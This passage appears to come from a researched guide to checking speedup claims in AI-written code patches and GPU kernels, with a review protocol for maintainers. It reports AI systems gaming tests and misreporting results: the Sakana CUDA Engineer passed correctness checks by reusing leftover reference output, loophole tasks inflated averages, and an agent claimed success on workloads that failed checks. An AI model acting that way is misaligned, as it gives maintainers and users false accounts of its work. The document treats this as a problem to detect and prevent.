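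The overall result is the arithmetic mean of the scores, with incorrect solutions scored as 0. An arithmetic mean works better for these scores than for speedups because every score lies between 0 and 1, so one extremely fast result can't dominate. A candidate that beats the limit gets no bonus. Lin and colleagues treat such a case as a reason to inspect both the submission and the limit, since SOLAR uses only the sizes of arrays and doesn't account for savings that depend on their values.

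Lin and colleagues use the PyTorch reference to check outputs but not to set the baseline, because it is written for readability and may be slow. For future scoring, the baseline is the fastest valid solution that a group of AI agents found for each problem. The researchers haven't released these solutions, so outsiders can't recompute a score. They may also replace the solutions with faster ones, which would lower a kernel's score. For example, a kernel that takes 75 µs with a limit of 50 µs would drop from 0.67 to 0.55 if the baseline improved from 100 µs to 80 µs.

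The agents' solutions had a median score of 0.732 when the PyTorch reference was the baseline, meaning they closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. Their speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to how close they came to the limit, with a correlation of 0.10. Some were 10× faster than PyTorch and still took more than ten times the minimum time. Lin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between the score and the share of the gap closed, but this is weak support for the score. When both use the same baseline, the score equals 1 ÷ (2 − share closed), so the two have to rise together.

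A patch with a low score can still be worth merging. With a limit of 50 µs and a baseline of 100 µs, a kernel that takes 150 µs scores 0.33, but a project whose current code takes 300 µs would still get a 2× speedup from merging it.

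## Whether both versions do the same work

A patch can also look fast because it does less than the code it replaces. One rejected patch that Qi and colleagues re-ran was for browser-use, a library that lets AI agents operate a web browser. The new code was 1.19× faster, but it found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on the test page. If the old code found all of them, the new code took about 26% more time per element found.

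A speedup compares two ways of producing the same result. If the results differ, the ratio compares two different jobs, and a function that does nothing would have the best timing. Deciding which differences count is the hard part.

### What counts as the same result

The strictest test requires both versions to produce identical bytes. This suits a program that sorts names or adds up an invoice in whole cents, but it is too strict for most floating-point calculations. A computer rounds after every floating-point operation, so the order of the operations affects the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can store only multiples of 8 near 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A patch that splits a long sum among several threads changes the order of the additions, so the last digits of the total will often differ.

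A difference between the two versions' results doesn't show which version is less accurate. To find out, a reviewer can calculate the answer in higher precision and compare both results with it. If the original's result is 3 millionths too high and the patched version's is 1 millionth too low, they differ by 4 millionths, but the patched version is more accurate.

A database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so it's usually fair to sort both versions' outputs before comparing them. But if a page displays only the first ten rows, a new order can change which rows users see.

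Changed defaults are easier to overlook. Suppose a patch to a backup program rewrites a loop and also lowers the default compression level, and a backup now takes 60 seconds instead of 100. The patched program takes 95 seconds at the old compression level, so the new loop gives a 1.05× speedup. The rest of the gain comes from compressing less, which makes the files larger. Faster backups may be worth the disk space, but the maintainers should know they are making that choice.

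### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models translate PyTorch operations into GPU kernels and then repeatedly revise them for speed. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that it matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks and 50× or more on a few operations. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, wrote that the company also claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. The company's own results, before anyone outside had checked them, gave a median speedup of 1.34× over all 250 tasks, so that claim described exceptional results.

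A Twitter user, @main_horse, timed one of the published examples and found it about 3× slower than PyTorch. The example also passed the correctness check when PyTorch's version ran first but failed when PyTorch's version ran second. A correct function gives the same answer whatever ran before it, so this suggested that the new code was reusing PyTorch's answer.

The cause was reused memory. When a program no longer needs an array, PyTorch keeps the memory and reuses it for the next array of a suitable size, usually without clearing it. If the reference version has just run, the new kernel's output array may occupy memory that still holds the correct answer. A kernel that writes nothing, or fills in only part of the array, then passes the check. An author could leave part of the array unwritten by accident, for example by launching too few threads to cover it.

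Sakana had seen a similar problem before the announcement. According to Halfacree's original article, it had discarded some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. By 24 February, the company had acknowledged that a memory exploit let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. It apologized, tightened its test harness and promised a revised paper. CEO David Ha's new estimate of the gains was "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or about 1.1× to 2×, according to a Nikkei Asia headline in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

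The version of the report that describes the exploit says it occurred in "a small percentage of cases" and still lists speedups of 50× or more. But a small percentage of faulty kernels can invalidate a large share of the best results, because a kernel that skips its work is likely to be the fastest. The system produced 17,481 kernels that passed the check, about 70 per task. If 1% of them skipped their work and were spread at random, about half of the tasks would have at least one, and it could easily be the fastest kernel for its task.

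That September, Sakana's researchers ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13× (Lange, Sun et al., 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). Much of this speedup came from tasks with loopholes, such as outputs so small that rounding error could dominate them, or outputs that hardly changed when the random inputs did. Without those tasks, the average was 1.49×. Excluding a task also removes any real gain on it, so 1.49× is the average for the remaining tasks, not a corrected average for all 200.

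The robust-kbench benchmark tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings. It also covers the backward pass, the calculation needed to train a neural network. Language models first read each kernel and predict whether it will work, which saves GPU time. On a set of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the model that checked for numerical errors was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to decide which kernels to test first, but not to replace the test.

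### Changed behavior in ordinary patches

Sehgal and colleagues timed each patch and also compared hashes of the two versions' output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the output does. The hashes differed for 42 of the 82 patches, for example because of new defaults or error messages. Of those 42 patches, 18 were faster, compared with 14 of the 40 whose output stayed the same, so changed output doesn't explain most of the speedups. But more than half of the 32 faster patches also changed the program's output, and Sehgal and colleagues advise against merging such a patch based on its description alone.

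A hash can't distinguish a reworded message from a wrong answer. Qi and colleagues examined the differences directly with generated tests, which ran all the performance-relevant changed lines in 28 of their 30 merged patches. The outputs differed in 24 patches. In ten of these, the change was intended or had no consequence for callers, as when a parser reported an error on input that used to make it hang. The other 14 are the patches with changes not mentioned in the PR. In ten of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function is meant to handle.

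The java-util patch is one of the ten, because its binary search needs sorted keys. Suppose the keys are stored as 9, 7, 4, 2 and the program looks for 9. The search checks a key near the middle, say 4. Because 9 is larger, it then searches only the keys after 4 and reports that 9 doesn't exist. The patched map missed keys inserted in descending order, and the project later fixed the fault. Some of the PR's own tests already failed on the merged code.

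Another patch changed how numbagg, a Python library for array statistics, calculates covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The safe method finds both averages first, subtracts them from the data, and then multiplies the differences. A one-pass method reads the data only once and calculates

covariance = average of (*x* × *y*) − (average of *x*) × (average of *y*)

The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic. But if the values are near 1 million, their products are near 1 trillion, where 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0001 apart. Rounding errors build up as the program adds the products, and subtracting two huge, nearly equal numbers can then leave mostly rounding error. Qi and colleagues measured a relative error of 13% once the values were offset by a million. Both methods work well on data centered on zero, which is the usual choice for a quick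 test.

The PRs' tests included none of the inputs that exposed these changes, and they ran all the performance-related changed lines in only 10 of the 30 patches. Such faults can matter far more than speed. For example, one of the other patches changed a permission check so that a user could lose access granted by a parent role.

### Lower precision as a hidden trade

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data a program has to move, so code limited by memory bandwidth can run up to twice as fast, but each number is less precise. Lower precision was the most common reason for rejection in Lin and colleagues' tally of GPU submissions.

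A calculation can lose precision internally even if its input and output formats stay the same. FP16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant binary digits and can't represent odd numbers above 2,048. If a kernel adds up 4,096 ones and keeps the running total in FP16, the total gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. With a 32-bit total, the same inputs give 4,096. A test on an array of 1,000 ones would show no difference between the two.

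Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, checked whether AI-written kernels in a public collection keep a 32-bit total. Of the kernels to which the check applied, 13.8% did not. Models also have difficulty with low-precision operations. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), kernels from six models passed an average of 22.2% of the array shapes tested for the hardest operation, which uses 8-bit numbers, and every shape for the nine easiest.

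Lower precision can still be a good optimization. A PR description such as "1.8× faster, accurate to three digits instead of seven" gives the reviewer the information needed to decide whether to accept the change. If the description includes only the speedup, users lose digits without knowing it.

### Why one shape and a loose tolerance miss errors

KernelBench and similar benchmarks check a kernel on a few random inputs of one size and one number format, and accept small differences. PyTorch's comparison function, `allclose`, accepts a result *x* for a reference value *y* if

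|*x* − *y*| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |*y*|

The absolute tolerance can let wrong results pass when the correct ones are small. Softmax, for example, turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. In KernelBench's version, each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average result is about 0.0000025. Both tolerances are 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, so an output of all zeros would normally pass.

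*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes an AI-written softmax kernel that passed even though each row added up to 384 instead of 1, an error that adding up a single row would have exposed. Each row had 393,216 numbers, which is 384 × 1,024, so the kernel had probably scaled each block of 1,024 numbers to add up to 1 instead of the whole row. The average result would then be about 0.001, roughly 400 times too large but within the tolerance of 0.01 that KernelBench allows for 16-bit numbers.

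Rounding error itself suggests a better tolerance. The errors in a long sum partly cancel, so they grow roughly with the square root of the number of terms, *N*. Shah and Shrestha allow a difference of about

4 × ε × √*N* × typical size of the values

where ε is the relative spacing of the number format, about 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. For 10,000 values of around 1, that comes to 0.00004. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 is 250 times looser.

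Varying the input size exposes a different kind of error. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested 24 small kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 containing bugs of kinds that language models are known to make. All nine faulty kernels passed a check at one fixed size. Sarkar then ran each kernel on 30 random cases in each of two number formats, deliberately including awkward sizes, and compared the results with a 64-bit calculation. These tests caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 correct kernels. A slightly larger set of kernels got the same verdicts on five GPU models.

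One of the bugs was in softmax. The kernel processes numbers in blocks and pads a short row to fill the last block. The padding has to be minus infinity, because softmax raises *e* to the power of each number, and *e*^−∞ is zero. The faulty version padded with zeros, and *e*⁰ is 1. For a row of three zeros padded to four places, the correct results are 1/3 each, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4. There is no error when the row fills its blocks exactly, because no padding is needed. The faulty kernel failed 13 of the 30 random cases and 6 of 10 with awkward sizes, but none of 10 with regular sizes.

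Sarkar's evidence is weaker for the six bugs that distort results at almost every size. One of them leaves out the factor of 0.5 in GELU, which doubles the output. For an input of 1, the result would be 1.68 instead of 0.84, and a tolerance of 0.01 would catch that. The fixed check in the experiment must have been looser than KernelBench's, or its inputs must have been very small. However, a test whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1 could miss another of the six, a wrong slope for negative numbers. Sarkar planted all the bugs, so the experiment shows which kinds of error a weak check can miss but not how often such errors occur.

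Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 model-written kernels, each with a recorded speedup, from a collection whose own pipeline had accepted them. KernelBench's older check, with a tolerance of 0.01, passed 93.7% of them, but 62.1% broke at least one of the audit's stricter rules. In 39.5%, the fault didn't depend on any tolerance.

Most of that 39.5% comes from one rule. If the input contains a NaN ("not a number", a marker for an undefined result), the PyTorch version passes it on, whereas many of the kernels returned an ordinary number. This difference can hide a failure while a model is training, but it doesn't matter if a program's data never contains a NaN. Without this rule, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%, and the share with any violation falls from 62.1% to 42.9%.

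Shah and Shrestha also traced 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 broken outright and 8 to have errors that matter only under a stricter tolerance, and set aside the other 7 as outside the audit's scope. The standard check therefore accepts many faulty kernels, but 62.1% is too high an estimate of how many would harm a typical user.

Sakana's archive had fewer wrong answers in testing. Of 213 single-operation kernels that Sakana's system had marked correct, one gave wrong values in the main test, but 37 failed on other array shapes.

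### What an equivalence check can show

One mismatch shows that two versions differ, but matching outputs don't prove that they agree on untested inputs. If 300 random inputs all match, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of inputs drawn the same way would differ (3 ÷ 300). The tests can still miss faults that appear only under rare conditions. Two of the merged patches that Qi and colleagues examined failed only past a threshold. One threw an error on the 32nd component type, and the other let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active. Random tests with ten components or a hundred clients would never find either fault, however many ran.

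A reviewer can test some small functions on every possible input. A function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 inputs, which a computer can check in well under a second. But a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion, which would take nearly 600 years to check at a billion a second. For most patches, the reviewer has to choose inputs by looking for assumptions in the new version's code, such as that keys are sorted or that the row length is a multiple of 1,024.

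Comparing outputs one call at a time can also miss faults that appear only when a function is called repeatedly. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, a matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04× returned the same block of memory on every call instead of a new array. Each result was correct when the function returned it, but the next call could overwrite it. This would not affect a program that uses each result immediately, but a program that stores two results to compare them could end up with two copies of the second.

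A difference in output doesn't show which version is right. The old code may have contained a bug that the patch fixes, in which case requiring identical output would preserve the bug. The fix should then go into both versions before they are timed. Otherwise, the ratio also includes whatever time the fix adds or saves.

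## The measurement protocol a reviewer should demand

A reviewer can't check the six conditions from a PR description that gives only "import time: 520 ms → 400 ms". The missing information is in files that the author's agent already has or can produce with one more run. A project can list those files in its contribution guidelines so an agent can collect them while it works.

The PR description should state the claim with its workload, machine and absolute times, for example "importing a 10,000-row file takes 400 milliseconds instead of 520 on an eight-core server". The PR should also include one command that builds both versions from their commit IDs, runs them and saves every timing. Otherwise the reviewer has to reconstruct the comparison, and a different result could come from a mistake in the reconstruction.

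### Six requirements, each with a file and a check

1. *The timer covers all the work.* The author attaches the benchmark script. The reviewer finds the two places where it reads the clock and checks that the program waits for the GPU, background threads and lazy results before the second reading. A reviewer who knows how much data the program processes can also calculate the minimum time the hardware needs.
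2. *The machine state is representative.* The author attaches a record of the processor model, its clock speed during the runs, the number of warm-up runs and the state of the caches, and explains which state users will have. The reviewer repeats the comparison with head first.
3. *The difference exceeds measurement error.* The author attaches every timing in the order the runs took place, alternating between base, head and a second set of base runs, and states how many candidates and benchmarks the agent tried. The reviewer calculates the interval for the speedup and compares the two sets of base timings.
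4. *The inputs are representative.* The author attaches the inputs, results for at least three sizes, and a profile showing how much of the program's time the changed code takes. The reviewer times both versions on an input that the author has not seen, and uses the profile to predict the gain for the whole program.
5. *The baseline is fair.* The author attaches the two commit IDs, the build settings and the library versions. The reviewer checks that the builds differ only by the patch and that their settings match production. If nobody can bring an old branch up to date, base should be the last commit that the branch shares with the default branch. Sehgal and colleagues used that commit because the base that GitHub reports can be newer, which would mix unrelated changes into the comparison.
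6. *Both versions do the same work.* The author attaches both versions' output from the timed runs and lists every intended difference. The reviewer compares the versions again on inputs the patch might handle badly, such as an empty list, unsorted keys or an odd array size, and calls the function twice in a row.

### Signs of trouble in a benchmark script

Many faults are visible in the script, and each has a short re-run that would expose it.

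| Failure | Sign in the script | Re-run that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The clock stops before the GPU finishes | No synchronization before the second clock reading | Ten times as many launches; the time per launch rises |
| The timed call postpones its work | Nothing reads the result | Read the whole result before stopping the clock |
| The cache is warmer than in production | Every repetition uses the same small input | Rotate through many inputs, or clear the cache between runs |
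| The second version benefits from running second | All base runs come before all head runs | Reverse the order |
| The gain is noise | A few runs, with only the best one printed | Time base against itself |
| The winner was lucky | A loop over candidates that prints the fastest | Time base and the winner again |
| The code fits the benchmark's inputs | Sizes that also appear as constants in the patch | Try a nearby size and differently distributed data |
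| The baseline is wrong | Only one commit checked out, or different build settings | Build both commits with production settings |
| The new code skips work | Output discarded or never compared | Compare outputs, clearing the output memory first |

A warning sign in the script, such as a missing GPU synchronization or cache clear, doesn't prove that the timing is wrong, because the benchmarking library may handle that step itself. A script with no warning signs isn't enough to show that the patch helps users, since it could time a workload that no user has.

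An unusually good result deserves a closer look even if it passes every automated check, as the Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends for KernelBench. The lab's minimum times assume perfect use of the hardware, which real code rarely achieves, so a GPU kernel that exactly matches its minimum time is also suspect.

### An acceptance rule fixed in advance

Maintainers should decide what result would justify a merge before they see the measurements, because someone who has already seen a 4% gain can easily find a reason why 4% is enough.

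Suppose a program imports customer records from text files, and parsing dates takes up about a fifth of the time. An agent's patch stores each parsed date so that the program parses every distinct date only once. The PR claims a 1.3× speedup, from 520 milliseconds to 400. The maintainers set this rule:

- *Minimum gain:* at least 1.10× on a typical customer file.
- *Certainty:* the 95% interval for that speedup lies entirely above 1×.
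- *No serious slowdown:* on every other input, the interval lies entirely above 0.97×.
- *Same output:* both versions produce identical records.

They then time 30 interleaved rounds on five inputs. The author supplied the first three, and the maintainers chose the last two.

| Input | Base | Head | Speedup (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rows | 40.8 ms | 40.5 ms | 1.01× (0.99 to 1.02) |
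| 10,000 rows, 200 distinct dates | 520 ms | 419 ms | 1.24× (1.22 to 1.26) |
| 200,000 rows, 200 distinct dates | 9.72 s | 7.66 s | 1.27× (1.25 to 1.29) |
| Typical customer file: 10,000 rows, 3,000 distinct dates | 520 ms | 450 ms | 1.16× (1.14 to 1.18) |
| 10,000 rows, every date different | 520 ms | 527 ms | 0.99× (0.98 to 1.00) |

The patch meets the three timing requirements. It processes the typical file 1.16× faster, and even in the worst case the interval stays above 0.97×. But no interval includes the 1.3× that the agent reported, perhaps because that figure came from the same timing it had used to choose between several candidates. Before merging, the maintainers should change the description to something like "1.16× on a typical file, with no gain on small files or when every date is different".

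The output check should import an American file and then a European one, because "03/04/2026" means March 4 in the first and 3 April in the second. If stored dates carry over from one file to the next, the European file could end up with the wrong dates, and a patch with that fault should fail however fast it is.

Requiring the whole interval to stay at or above the 0.97× slowdown limit keeps noise from hiding a slowdown, but it can also reject harmless patches. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5%, 30 independent runs of each version give an interval of about ±2.6%. A patch that has no effect on an input would then fail nearly four times in ten. With 80 runs of each version, it would fail about one time in thirty.

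The right thresholds also depend on how much work it takes to accept a patch. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) describes a system that automatically speeds up Rust code translated from C. It accepts a rewrite that makes the whole project 0.1% faster, provided that no single operation slows down by more than 1.0% and slows the total by more than 0.3%. A hundred such gains would add up to about 10%, and nobody has to review each rewrite by hand. A maintainer who has to read and maintain the new code would normally want much more than 0.1%.

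That system measures 10 pairs of runs and can extend the test to 20 and then 40, which saves time when the answer is clear early. An author who does this should fix the stopping points in advance and use a stricter interval. If the author checks an ordinary 95% interval at all three points and stops as soon as it rules out "no change", the 5% risk of finding a change that isn't there roughly doubles.

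A patch that adds a cache should also have a limit on memory use. Of the 82 patches that Sehgal and colleagues measured, 21 clearly increased the use of at least one resource, such as memory, processor time or data read.

### Who should run the measurement

A reviewer would naturally start with the author's own log, because the author knows what the patch should speed up. But the agent that wrote the patch usually also chose the workload and the settings, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. For example, an agent that thinks customers' files contain 200 distinct dates will write a cache for such files and then test it on a file like that.

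By rerunning the author's command, a reviewer can check whether the figures are real, belong to the right commits and hold on a second machine. That check would have exposed the Blender patch. But a rerun repeats any fault in the script. If the script stops timing too early, it will do so on both machines, and the results will match.

Running benchmarks in the project's own test system tests the patch with build settings and inputs that the patch's author did not choose. However, the project's existing benchmarks may barely exercise the changed code. A timing of the base version stored last week is also a poor comparison, because the machine may have changed since.

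The project also has to keep control of the benchmark. Suppose an agent renames a function and updates the benchmark to match, but also shortens its list from 10,000 items to 1,000 so that the tests finish sooner. If the test system runs the new benchmark on head and compares the time with a stored result for base, it may report a 10× speedup, even though the agent did nothing dishonest and every figure is accurate. The project can prevent this mistake by taking the benchmark files, inputs and limits from the default branch, and only the code under test from the PR. If the benchmark needs to change, the reviewer can run the new version on both base and head.

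*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that the evaluator controls the measurement. It tests code that AI agents write for Huawei's Ascend processors. Agents can practice on 20 published cases for each of 53 operations, but the ranking will also use 80 cases per operation that stay on the evaluators' server. The test harness runs heavy calculations until the processor's clock speed is steady, clears the L2 cache between timed runs, and starts a new process for each operation. At least half of the published cases have awkward array sizes, many based on prime numbers such as 1,009, because a size like 1,024 suits the hardware unusually well.

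A submission earns credit for speed only if the harness can validate its output and attribute the measured time to the submitted code. If a time is shorter than the calculated hardware minimum, the evaluators review both the measurement and the calculation. They also inspect precompiled code by hand, because the automated checks can't establish where it came from. The design is sensible, but Gao and colleagues give no figures on how many faulty results these measures catch, and Huawei had not yet opened the public ranking when the paper appeared.

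### A workload from someone who has not seen the claim

A workload can make a claim look better simply because its writer knew the claim. Sehgal and colleagues hid the PR's description from their build agent, and their test harness moved the repository's history where the agent could not reach it. The workload had to give the same result every time, take between 0.5 and 30 seconds on base and run without a network. The agent could replace an outside service with a stand-in, but it could not alter the code under test. The harness then checked the workload itself, and the researchers searched the agent's transcript for any sign that it had looked up the PR on GitHub.

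The agent produced a usable workload for 91 of the first 150 PRs (61%), at about $0.37 per PR. If every attempt cost that much, each usable workload cost about $0.61, excluding the machines that ran the measurements. Of the other 59 PRs, 14 only added new code that base could not run, 13 needed an outside service and 4 needed a GPU. In 16 cases the agent reported success, but its workload failed the harness's checks. A project that uses such an agent therefore needs to verify the workload before trusting a result.

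A reviewer should use a blind workload alongside the author's. For the date cache, a blind agent might generate 10,000 random dates and find no gain. That result and the author's 1.24× could both be right, and the reviewer would then have to find out which workload is closer to customers' files. If both workloads show a similar gain, the evidence is much stronger than two runs of the author's script, since the two workloads probably don't share mistakes.

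For most PRs, the author should propose the workload and the project's test system should run it. A blind workload is worth adding when the claimed speedup is the main reason to accept a large or risky change.

### Checking the stated reason with a trace

A patch can be faster for a different reason from the one in its description, and the actual reason helps predict who will benefit. A patch that reads less data should help users with slow disks, while one that spreads the work over more processor cores may not help on a server that is already busy.

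Programs use system calls to have the operating system do things such as open or read a file. A trace records these calls and other events, such as the time a thread spends waiting for a lock. Hardware counters count the instructions the processor carries out. Before taking any measurements, Sehgal and colleagues decided which of these signals should change for each reason commonly given in pull requests.

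| Reason given in the PR | Expected change from base to head |
|---|---|
| Reads files fewer times | Fewer calls to open or read files, or fewer bytes read |
| Caches results | Fewer instructions or system calls |
| Uses less memory or copies less data | Fewer memory pages allocated or loaded |
| Reduces locking | Less time waiting for locks |
| Runs work in parallel | Less elapsed time, but no less processor time |
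| Stops waiting for input and output | Less time during which the main thread is idle |

At least one expected signal appeared in 34 of the 82 patches. It appeared in 28 of the 32 faster patches, 3 of the 28 with no clear change, and 3 of the 22 slower ones.

Much of this agreement rests on the instruction count, which is weak evidence for any particular reason. Among the faster patches, the count fell for 88% of the reasons the PRs gave, but also for 77% of the reasons they didn't give, because almost any speedup removes instructions. Signals from the operating-system trace were more specific, appearing for 49% of the stated reasons and 29% of the others. A matching signal therefore makes the stated reason more likely but doesn't prove it. If the signal is missing, the reviewer should ask whether the workload ever reached the conditions that matter.

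A trace can reveal extra work that timings miss, as it did for Copilot's PR 453 to the photo manager iPhotron. According to its description, the patch removed a slowdown in database queries for later pages of results and loaded photos on demand instead of all at once. On the blind workload, the time fell from 2.60 seconds to 2.28, a speedup of 1.14×. But system calls rose from 74,797 to 261,258, and the program read 2.47 times as much data, used 1.32 times as much processor time, and ran 32 threads instead of 19.

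The patched program seems to have finished sooner by doing more work in parallel. If so, it could be slower on a computer with only one core free, where extra processor time adds directly to the wait. The patch may still help people who open later pages of a very large photo library, which the workload might not have tested. The reviewer should ask the author for a trace of that case.

Copilot's PR 19520 to mlflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, was described as transferring files in larger pieces, and the trace matched that description. Read calls fell from 17,215 to 4,063 for the same amount of data, and the speedup was 1.22×. A reviewer can reasonably expect the gain to carry over to other large files.

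A trace can also show a developer where to start looking for the cause of a slowdown. The other iPhotron patch, which was 11 times slower with 500 unrelated files in its thumbnail folder, made 12,294 calls to list the folder's contents instead of 294.

On Linux, `strace -c` counts a program's system calls and `perf stat` counts its instructions. Tracing slows the program down, so the reviewer should collect the trace and the timings in separate runs, as Sehgal and colleagues did.

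### A performance test that fails on the base

A measurement shows that the patch is faster at merge, but a later change can undo the gain without anyone noticing. A performance test can guard against that if it fails on base and passes on head. A test that passes on both would also pass if someone restored the slow code.

Few tests meet the requirement that they fail on the base code because of its performance. Qi and colleagues ran the tests that came with 30 merged patches, and only 2 patches had tests that did. The tests could run on the base code for 28 of the patches, and for 17 of those they passed. The test in rsbuild's PR 6060 set a time limit over 2,000 times as long as the base code needed.

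A better test for rsbuild would repeat the call, since 41 microseconds is too short to time reliably. The old code would take about 410 milliseconds for 10,000 calls. If the new code took 205 milliseconds, a limit of 290 would be about 1.4 times the new time, and the old time would be about 1.4 times the limit. Cal.com's `getSlots` went from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, so a limit of 650 milliseconds would be about 9 times the new time, and the old time would be about 9 times the limit.

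A time limit works badly as a test for a small speedup. The date cache cut the time on the author's file from 520 milliseconds to 419, so a limit halfway between them is only about 11% from each, and timings on a busy test machine could easily cross it. Counting operations is more reliable. On a file with 200 distinct dates, a test could allow at most 300 calls to the date parser. Base makes 10,000 calls and head makes 200, so base would fail and head would pass on every machine.

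A call count doesn't replace a timing, and the presence of a performance test isn't evidence of a speedup. In Qi and colleagues' sample, 3 of the 9 merged patches whose tests checked performance met the success criterion, compared with 15 of the 21 others. The groups are too small to show that such tests make a difference.

### Reviewer time and missing hardware

Maintainers may not have time to follow the whole protocol. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated PRs get no review. Adding an hour of reading to every PR would make both problems worse, so the author's agent and automated runs should do most of the work.

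These measurements can take little machine time. Qi and colleagues re-ran each rejected patch in one container with two processors and a 30-minute limit, which was enough to reproduce or refute 19 of the 23 claims. Running every benchmark in a project would often take too long. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the performance test suites of ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and 8.75 hours.

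A project can limit the run to tests that reach the changed code. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system that uses profiles to improve code iteratively, selects its correctness tests this way. It ran 66% to 99% fewer tests than the full suites on GSO, and 47% to 98% fewer on a smaller version of SWE-fficiency. A project could select benchmarks the same way, although it might miss one that depends on the change indirectly, for example through a data file.

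The order of the checks also saves time. Reading the script and estimating the function's share of the running time take minutes. If the changed code accounts for 0.03% of the running time, the reviewer can reject a claimed speedup of the whole program without running anything.

Timings are harder to verify without the right hardware, especially for GPU kernels. A reviewer who lacks the GPU can still read the script and calculate the minimum possible run time from the GPU's published specifications. A cheaper GPU can often check the output, though its timings would not apply to the original GPU. To verify the speed, the project needs access to the hardware or a second person who has it. If neither is available, the maintainers can merge the patch as an optional setting and describe the speedup as the author's measurement on a named GPU. That is reasonable if the code is easy to remove, but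 less so if it adds hundreds of lines that the maintainers must support but cannot run.

End-to-end tests also take a lot of resources, but a GPU kernel that is correct in isolation can still cause problems in the application. In tests by Huang and colleagues, only 48% of the attempts that passed all the unit tests also preserved the accuracy of the AI model that used the kernel. A project should therefore run the whole application at least once before making a new GPU kernel the default.

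### When reading the code is enough

Some patches clearly reduce the work the code does. In PR 62056 to ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, Copilot changed the code that prepares to validate a request's parameters. The old code allocated two arrays with space for every parameter, while the new code keeps a list of only the parameters that need validation. The new code is now in *ValidationEndpointFilterFactory.cs*. The patch added 21 lines and deleted 16, all in one file. The maintainer noted the lack of a benchmark but found the change "straightforward to review" as long as it broke no tests, and the project merged it after 6.8 days.

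That was a reasonable decision. A reader can see without a measurement that the new code stores fewer items, but not how much time users will save. The effect is probably small, because ASP.NET Core normally runs this preparation once for each endpoint (an address that the application serves) and not for every request. A benchmark might well have shown no speedup, and the patch would still have been harmless.

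Reading a patch is much less reliable when the gain depends on runtime behavior, as with the wavesurfer.js cache, which never worked for decoded audio, and the java-util search, which was slower on small maps. A reviewer can accept a patch on reading alone if it only removes work, is easy to undo and comes with no numerical claim. An author who writes "30% faster" in the description should measure the speedup or delete the number.

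### Matching the demands to the claim and the risk

The full protocol would be excessive for a two-line deletion, but a new cache in a permission system needs more evidence than a single log.

| Patch | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Removes a little work and claims no number | A careful reading and the existing tests |
| Claims a number, in a small change that is easy to undo | The author's command and raw timings, rerun once by the project with a control |
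| Adds a cache, parallel work or lower precision | All six requirements, with an unseen input, a memory limit and an output comparison |
| Affects permissions, payments or stored data, or adds a lot of code | All of the above, plus a blind workload, a test of the whole program and extra tests of the changed lines |

The size of the claimed speedup determines what the reviewer should check first. Random error can't explain an 80× speedup, so a few runs are enough to confirm that the measured times differ. The reviewer should focus on checking the clock, the baseline and the output, because skipped work can easily produce a ratio that large. A 3% claim needs many interleaved runs, several builds and an A/A control, since noise or a favorable memory layout could explain the whole difference.

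A patch's risk can outweigh its speedup. Suppose a patch makes a permission check 5× faster by caching its results, and the check takes 1% of the time spent on each request. Each request becomes less than 1% faster, and a mistake could let someone see another customer's data. Even an accurate measurement of the speedup would be a poor reason to merge that patch.
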